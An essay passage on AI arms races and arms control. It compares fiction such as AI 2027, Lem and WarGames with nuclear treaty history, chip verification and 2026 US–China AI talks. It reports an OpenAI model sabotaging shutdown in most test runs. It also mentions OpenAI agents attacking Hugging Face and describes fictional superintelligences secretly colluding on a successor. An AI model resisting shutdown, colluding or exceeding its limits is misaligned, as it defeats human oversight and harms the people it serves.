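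Rivals with different goals can still have a reason to bargain. James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war destroys things of value, there is usually a settlement both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two machines are fighting over resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 from a war, so any split that gives both more than 30 is better. Fearon attributed actual wars partly to the difficulty of making binding promises. A joint successor is meant to solve this, since neither machine has to trust the other once Consensus-1 is in charge.

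But each machine would have to make sure that the successor had the agreed aims. The bargain therefore requires the machines to solve the alignment problem, which the companies in the story could not solve for their own systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that the machines succeed.

### Putting numbers on a story

*AI 2027* goes month by month through 2027, whereas Jones gives no dates that a reader could check. The scenario's main measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. An early system makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. By September 2027 the American company has 300,000 copies of a system that thinks roughly 50 times as fast as a person, and together they make a year's progress in about a week. The scenario also estimates computing power, and its two endings depend on whether a committee votes six to four to continue or to slow down.

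The numbers make some of the scenario's premises easier to find. In one version of the forecast behind it, each doubling in the length of task that AI can handle takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6. The endless series adds up to 40 months, so the forecast reaches tasks of unlimited length within that time, whatever length it starts from. A physicist who writes as titotal criticised this feature in 2025. The forecasters assumed the speed-up because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. That is plausible, but the 10 percent figure was a guess.

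In February 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of their descriptions of events were on schedule. At that pace, something they had placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in the spring of 2029. (The scenario expects progress to accelerate, so a constant pace is only a rough guide.)

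They deserve credit for making predictions that could fail and publishing the result. But they graded the predictions themselves, and 2025 was the easiest part to predict. A good grade for that year is weak evidence about whether two superintelligent systems would make a secret deal.

### Armies that need only instinct

Lem took nearly the opposite view of military machines in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, his 1983 review of an imaginary military history from 2105. In this history, artificial intelligence matters because it does not become a copy of the human mind.

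Lem first argues that complicated weapons are unreliable. He writes that a system with a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, is certain to break down, though the chance is actually about 63 percent if the failures are independent. He adds that faster weapons leave less time to correct mistakes, until a billionth of a second can decide a battle and victory becomes a matter of luck.

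His next premise is about cost. A fighter plane cost about as much as a good car in the First World War and as much as thirty cars in the Second. If prices keep rising at this rate, in eighty years a superpower will be able to afford only 20 to 25 planes. Meanwhile, computing becomes as cheap as corn because engineers breed bacteria that produce circuits. Armies therefore replace a few expensive machines with enormous numbers of tiny ones.

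These tiny machines don't have to be intelligent. Lem's example is a wasp that paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, goes in to check it, drags the cricket inside and lays an egg on it. He thinks the wasp may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck or guide a missile. His historians conclude that engineers should have copied instinct from the start, since 97.8 percent of jobs don't require intelligence. Intelligence can even be a handicap in a soldier, who wants to live, whereas a bee will sting even though it dies as a result.

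Lem bases the last step of his argument on the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs but did little harm to insects. He argues that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing has to be to survive it. His synthetic insects, or "synsects", can dig themselves in on a nuclear battlefield and crawl out after the explosion. Some swarms carry specks of plutonium that join into a bomb at the target. This would hardly work, because a bomb blows itself apart with little effect unless its plutonium comes together in a tiny fraction of a second.

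The war in Ukraine supports Lem's argument about cost, since drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. But people steer most of those drones, and the wasp is an awkward example for Lem. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a short distance while she was checking her burrow, she brought it back and checked the burrow again. He repeated this about forty times with the same result. Later experimenters found some wasps less rigid, but an enemy would still look for such habits in a synsect and exploit them.

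Lem's most disturbing conclusion is that war becomes hard to distinguish from natural disaster. A swarm of synsects (artificial insects) can divert a hurricane, spread a cattle disease or make the rain corrosive, and a captured synsect can't be interrogated. Some governments even fake disasters on their own territory, clumsily enough that citizens see they are artificial and blame the enemy.

If a secret attack looks exactly like a natural storm, the storm gives an investigator no evidence about whether there was an attack. Someone who thought an attack 1 percent likely beforehand should still think so afterwards, and someone already sure of the neighbour's malice will stay sure. Deterrence by retaliation also fails, because the victim may not know there is anyone to punish.

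### Why Lem seems to contradict himself

In *Golem XIV*, the Pentagon needs the greatest mind it can build, while the armies in *Weapon Systems* do best with almost no mind. The machines' different jobs explain only part of this contrast. Golem is supposed to replace the general staff and a synsect replaces the private soldier, but the swarms eventually replace the generals too, without anyone designing a single master strategist for them. The complexity is in the swarm as a whole, which Lem compares to an ecosystem.

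Lem did not simply change his mind between 1973 and 1983 either, because he had already written about both swarms and thinking machines in 1964. Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, describes a much earlier version of the swarm in Lem's 1964 novel *The Invincible*. On a distant planet, machines have evolved for millions of years on solar power. Smaller machines need less energy, so tiny "flies" win through numbers and cooperation, without superior intellect. Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, with its evolved thinking machines, in the same year.

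Both ideas rest on Lem's belief that engineers should learn from evolution but have no reason to imitate people. Brown quotes Lem's statement in *Summa* that an exact electronic copy of a living brain will be possible, "but no one is going to do it". What evolves depends on the traits that the breeder or the environment favours. The Pentagon selects for intellect and ends up with a machine that philosophises. Battlefield conditions favour weapons that are cheap and likely to survive, which leads to machines like insects. *Golem XIV* supports the later argument for these insect-like weapons, because its machine's intelligence makes it useless as a weapon.

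The two works still differ on what wins wars. In the 1973 work, supporters of Lem's third race assume that better strategic thought gives a decisive advantage. In *Weapon Systems*, chance and numbers matter more, and no mind could grasp the whole battle. If *Weapon Systems* is right, a country that won a race for superintelligence might gain less on the battlefield than it expected.

### Moving the race to the moon

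Lem reused the synsects in *Peace on Earth*, published in Polish in 1987. In the novel, governments have given up on disarmament because any offer to scrap a weapon only convinces the other side that a newer one exists. They agree instead to send all their weapons to the moon, where machines in each country's sector keep developing new ones and no one is allowed to look at the results.

The agreement is ingenious because no country has to stop competing. It assumes that people will stop worrying about weapons they can't see. The world is relieved at first, but soon everyone fears that the machines on the moon will invade the earth. As with the Pentagon's imaginary Soviet computer, a lack of news makes people more afraid. The governments then send a man to find out what is happening, which defeats the purpose of not looking.

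### The film that Reagan watched

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) is the clearest case where a story about a military computer affected policy. In a surprise drill, many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, so the Air Force replaces them with a computer called WOPR. A teenager connects to it by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch the missiles. It stops after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and then simulating every war plan it has, without finding a winner.

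The happy ending has a weak premise. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, but for WOPR, as for Wiener's machine, the result of a war depends on the scoring rules. If those rules had awarded victory to the side with more survivors, WOPR could have played the same games and launched.

The screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, a computer security expert at RAND, about the plot's other premise, that an outsider could get in by telephone. He told them that even a secure military computer might have an outside connection so that people could work from home at weekends. Ware had been warning about such risks for years and had written a 1970 report for the Defense Department on how to protect shared computers.

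Ronald Reagan, a family friend of one of the screenwriters, saw the film soon after its release. He described the plot to members of Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and asked for a review. Within a week the Joint Chiefs reported that such a break-in was technically possible. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

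The film was probably not the only cause. In the summer of 1983 real teenage hackers got into a computer at Los Alamos, which would have worried officials in any case. But the sequence of events is good evidence that a story can make someone with the power to act notice a known danger. Lem's narrator in *Weapon Systems* jokes that the safest way to hide a true idea is to publish it as science fiction, but a president took notice of Ware's warning only after it appeared in a film.

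Reagan's directive dealt with computer intruders but not with the film's larger argument, that officers who hesitate are a safeguard and the Air Force should not replace them with a machine. The public also remembered the hacking better than the launch keys, so an author can't choose which premise an audience will take seriously.

### Is a vivid story evidence?

The main objection to using fiction in this way is that people mistake a vivid possibility for a probable one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although two events together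 can't be more likely than either one alone.

Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. Kokotajlo and his co-writers knew this when they published *AI 2027*. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the main events. Many readers saw only the title and missed that Kokotajlo thought it about as likely as not that the events would take until 2028 or longer.

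An author can also make anything happen. Jones decided that Colossus would find an ally, and Badham decided that WOPR would learn that nuclear war can't be won. It is also easy to pick out correct predictions afterwards. Lem's narrator boasts that his 1967 novel *His Master's Voice* anticipated the American plan to exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race, but anyone who credits Lem with that prediction must also count the circuit-making bacteria against him.

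These objections are decisive if someone wants to know how likely a disaster is. They matter much less when someone claims that a system is safe, because one believable failure shows that the claim is too strong. Kubrick only had to show that an automatic deterrent has no way of dealing with a mad general, not that mad generals are common. A film can't tell officials how likely such a failure is or whether they can prevent it, so they have to find that out separately.

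Strategists use imagination for much the same purpose. Kahn began as a physicist working on weapons design, but according to an essay in Prospect, he concluded that understanding nuclear conflict required "the embrace of imagination". Comedy can help by making people look at a premise they have stopped noticing. Terry Southern, who wrote the script with Kubrick and George, recalls in an essay for The Criterion Collection that Kubrick planned a straightforward melodrama until he decided that nuclear war was "too outrageous" to treat conventionally.

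A war game has one important advantage over a novel because its players don't control each other. Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent may do one of them. In June 1983, ten days after *WarGames* opened, the Pentagon began a secret exercise called Proud Prophet to test its ideas for fighting a nuclear war, including small demonstration strikes and attacks on Soviet leaders. The players found that the standard American strategy could lead to a nuclear holocaust. They couldn't learn from the game how likely such a war was, but it gave them good reason to doubt a plan that had looked workable on paper.

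## Can the competition be limited by agreement?

Several nuclear agreements limited what the United States and the Soviet Union built, although they came slowly and some later collapsed. In November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of talks in Geneva on limiting nuclear missiles in Europe. Four years later, the two countries agreed to destroy every missile of the type they had been negotiating over and to let each other's inspectors watch. Only some of the conditions that made such agreements possible hold for AI.

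### The American offer of 1946

In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a group of American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving up the monopoly. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. The group doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a country's peaceful plants from its weapons plants. Under the proposal, only the authority could lawfully run plants for the dangerous stages, so an inspector who found a country running one would not have to work out what it was for.

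The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out the controls. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

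Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check the Soviet Union. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and who expect any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead to look just as unfair to its rivals. But Stalin badly wanted a bomb of his own, so he might have refused a fairer plan too.

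### What the later agreements limited

The next agreements were much less ambitious. Chris McGuire has worked for the US government on both arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. (This is slightly too strong, since both countries signed a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica.) During the crisis, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline".

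That August they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, largely because nobody could reliably tell a small one from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The negotiators therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | American and Soviet strength |
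|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | No checks needed | United States far ahead |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in air, space and water | Air samples, satellites, underwater sensors | United States far ahead |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | International inspectors who measure nuclear material | Soviet Union catching up |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Roughly equal |
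| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Visits to bases, inspectors at factory gates | Roughly equal overall |
| START, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Exchanges of data, visits | Roughly equal |

In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers because satellites could see them. They did not limit warheads, and both later put more warheads on each missile. By 1987 they were willing to let inspectors in, which made finer distinctions possible. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

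### Did the agreements require equal strength?

In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that past treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals. He claims that every strategic arms agreement between two countries either followed parity or came after one of them decided it could not win. The second condition makes this claim hard to test, because any agreement between unequal countries can be counted as one side giving up.

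The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Large cuts came only after both countries had a second-strike capability, so that neither expected to gain much from more warheads. But they agreed on the hotline and the test ban when the American arsenal was several times the size of the Soviet one. Those agreements required a shared fear and let the United States keep its lead. Even in 1972 the two forces were only roughly equal. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 50% more land-based missiles than the United States, which had more bombers and more warheads.

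Whether the United States and China are roughly equal in AI depends on the measure. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, puts the American lead in the best models at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). McGuire estimates eight months. But he also estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Mahmood puts the figure at around 4 percent. China would therefore prefer an agreement that limited computing power, because it has little to give up, and the United States would want to protect its lead in computing power.

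Shared fear is harder to find. McGuire notes that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility. Anthropic's Mythos model came closest to frightening both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over the model in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

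### Are chips the new plutonium?

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb, so its inspectors weigh the material and look for gaps in the records. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would treat advanced chips the same way. Girish Sastry and his co-authors made the fullest case for this in 2024. They argued that compute is a good thing to govern because it can be detected and measured, a few companies dominate its supply, and suppliers can refuse to sell it.

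Inspectors can check a declared number of chips quite well by sampling. Suppose a country declares that a million chips are in its registered data centers, but has secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. A sample of 300 would also be enough for a larger total if the same percentage were missing. But this check covers only registered chips. It would miss chips made in a secret factory, much as inspectors visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s missed its secret nuclear program.

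Large data centers are also fairly easy to find. One with 100,000 advanced chips can use about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and gives off nearly all of it as heat. A plant that enriches uranium for bombs uses far less power, and Iran put one inside a mountain.

But chips, unlike plutonium, can be used remotely. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese organisations looking for restricted American chips through cloud services. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A count of chips would therefore be meaningful only if inspectors also knew who was using them.

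Inspection is the weakest part of the comparison. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bombs need about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. A chip looks the same whether it is training a tutor for schoolchildren or a program that attacks power grids. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Researchers have no equivalent test for what harm an AI system might do. They are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

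An agreement could instead limit how much computing is used to train a single model, which inspectors could check without understanding the model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat short pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. The inspectors could then estimate how much training had been done, though the developer would need some assurance that they were not copying its methods.

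### What the inspectors would miss

In a 2023 study of the record of nuclear inspections, Mauricio Baker concluded that checking compliance with an AI agreement that covers only projects using a great deal of hardware could be manageable. With the right preparations, he argued, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted a serious agreement.

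McGuire says any agreement with China now would be "impossible to verify". This is compatible with Baker's view, because Baker describes what governments could check after years of preparation, most of which they have not done.

AI models are easy to copy. One with a trillion internal settings, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. When the United States and the Soviet Union crushed or burned a missile under the INF Treaty, that missile could not be used again, but a country could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and still have a hidden copy.

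Better methods also reduce the number of chips a project needs, as Sastry and his co-authors concede. Suppose training a forbidden system takes three months on a million chips, and a country has hidden 10,000. At the start of the agreement, the hidden chips would need 25 years. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing to a third each year, then after a little over four years the same chips could train the system in three months. Physics sets much firmer limits on how little plutonium a bomb can use. A cap on computing can therefore delay a forbidden system, but governments would have to keep lowering the cap or slow research on algorithms as well.

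Sastry and his co-authors also concede that some dangerous systems need little computing, such as specialised models for designing biological molecules. Developers might spread a large training run over many small sites, though connecting them would slow the training. A government that monitored all large-scale computing could threaten privacy and gain too much power over its citizens.

Inspectors under an AI agreement might have to find smaller violations than nuclear inspectors did. American negotiators in the 1980s wanted to be able to respond in time to any violation large enough to matter, but they did not expect to catch every hidden missile. Fifty extra missiles make little difference when each side has thousands, but a single hidden project could matter a great deal if it produced superintelligence.

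### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and others at OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the IAEA. Most objections rest on the differences between AI and nuclear technology that Hatz lists. The speed of AI development is a particular problem because a new agency can take years to get the access it needs. The IAEA was proposed in 1953 and founded in 1957, but its inspectors got broad access to countries' nuclear material only in the 1970s.

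Another difficulty is whom the agency would inspect. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the United States and China, which lead the field. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's arsenals under treaties between the two governments. Bilateral agreements such as START are therefore a better model for inspecting the leading AI powers, and the IAEA is a better model for inspecting other countries.

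The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered countries without bombs help with peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, includes a similar bargain. Participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep chips from countries that refuse to join. Critics say such a club would deepen global inequality, and many governments have long said the same of the nuclear treaty. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

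### The case that arms control would be a disaster

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States to reject such schemes altogether. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. (They disclose that an AI system, Claude, largely wrote their section on the current state of AI.)

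Skeptics of a treaty expect China to cheat. An American company that broke the treaty would face courts, regulators and journalists, they argue, whereas the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. The skeptics think inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change.

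International cooperation might even spread the danger. Dodge and Hochberg note that after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, countries shared reactors and training that sometimes helped weapons programs. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would spread technology to China and its allies in the same way.

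Their history is partly right. Germany rearmed in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers failed to stop it. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program to make them. But that ban had no inspections, and neither did the Indian reactor. The Soviet Union also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, but American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government later admitted the violation and took the radar down. These cases are stronger evidence against promises that nobody can check than against agreements with good inspections.

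Gottemoeller (2025), the chief US negotiator of New START, told the Senate that "fifty years of evidence" show diplomacy can help to limit nuclear weapons. She was not talking about AI, but AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* applies that history to it. The article points out that the superpowers signed useful agreements while competing for military advantage and for sales of nuclear technology. It suggests that the United States reassure Beijing that it does not want to undermine the Chinese government's authority.

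Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and develop American AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that control of these supplies could last another five to ten years. Their plan has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but it needs much better tracking of chips than exists now, as they admit. Some of that tracking would also make an agreement easier to check. Developing AI faster also does nothing to make it easier to control. They report that one OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was.

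Dodge and Hochberg say China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control because it can exploit the result. McGuire, who also wants tighter chip controls, says China is extremely sceptical of arms control and unlikely to accept real limits. The record of talks fits McGuire's account better. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that they see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

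### The calls for restraint in September 2026

The movement to slow development of the most capable systems took its name from an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and from Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, which it could do without its competitors. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also endorsed the essay, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

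Politicians were more hostile. In TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the outlet that companies and countries both faced a prisoner's dilemma, because no company or country could risk slowing down alone.

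On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Mahmood describes its main provisions as internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, which are to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats during training and use. He objects that the accord is not legally binding and leaves out autonomous weapons.

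The accord also does not slow anyone down, so the companies' dilemma remains. It could still be useful practice, because auditors who learn to check a company's training runs without leaking its secrets will have done some of the preparation that Baker recommends.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Formal talks between the United States and China lapsed after Biden left office. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would resume, with the aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. In September he proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The American trade representative said that chip controls were not part of the discussion, according to Zee News' *Trump says, ‘whoever wins AI, wins’*. Trump and Xi agreed to the proposed alert channel when they met in Washington later that month.

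This is the closest thing in AI to the hotline of 1963. It doesn't require equal strength or inspections, but someone has to answer. Rush Doshi, who led the earlier talks for the Biden administration, says that Chinese officials did not pick up an existing line after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* quotes him as doubting that they would use a new one.

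A company also has to notice an incident before its government can report it, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, or what would happen next.

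The next round of the dialogue was due that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, suggests that more complex safety technologies require more trust to share, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. For instance, a country that shares a good test for dangerous hacking skills may reveal what its own models can do.

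Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. News reports describe the leaders' conversation and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they mention no separate session where officials exchanged testing methods, so it is unclear whether that planned exchange took place. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulation, but VOA reported that during the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

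Some analysts want the governments to take further small steps. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries define urgent safety concerns together and share research. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes extending the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. Like the test ban, these steps would leave the main competition unrestricted.

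### Should the United States get further ahead first?

Mahmood reports that unnamed American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating an AI agreement. This closely matches McGuire's advice, published before the May summit, that tighter export controls could widen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. But McGuire was writing as an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, not for the government. Bessent has come closest to stating the idea officially. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying that talks are possible "because we are in the lead", but he did not say how large the lead had to be.

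McGuire argues that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. If it faced a wide and growing gap, it might accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would fear that superior American models could catch it cheating. He says the abilities of models double every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the leader's models four times as capable, and a two-year lead makes them 64 times as capable.

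The plan would take a long time. Even if Chinese progress had stopped in May 2026, the lead would take 16 months to grow from eight months to 24. If Chinese developers moved at half the American speed, it would take 32 months, until January 2029. By McGuire's measure, American models would improve 256-fold in that time. McGuire would hold narrow safety talks in the meantime, but binding limits would have to wait until the systems were far more powerful than those that already worry both governments. A country that saw its rival deliberately widening the lead might also prefer sabotage to negotiation.

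The United States had a much greater advantage when it offered an agreement in 1946, because it had the only atomic bombs. It had also been working with Britain since 1944 to buy up the world's uranium, and General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet engineers found uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and tested a bomb in 1949. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, and Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". McGuire's plan depends on Bessent being right and on China's leaders agreeing with him.
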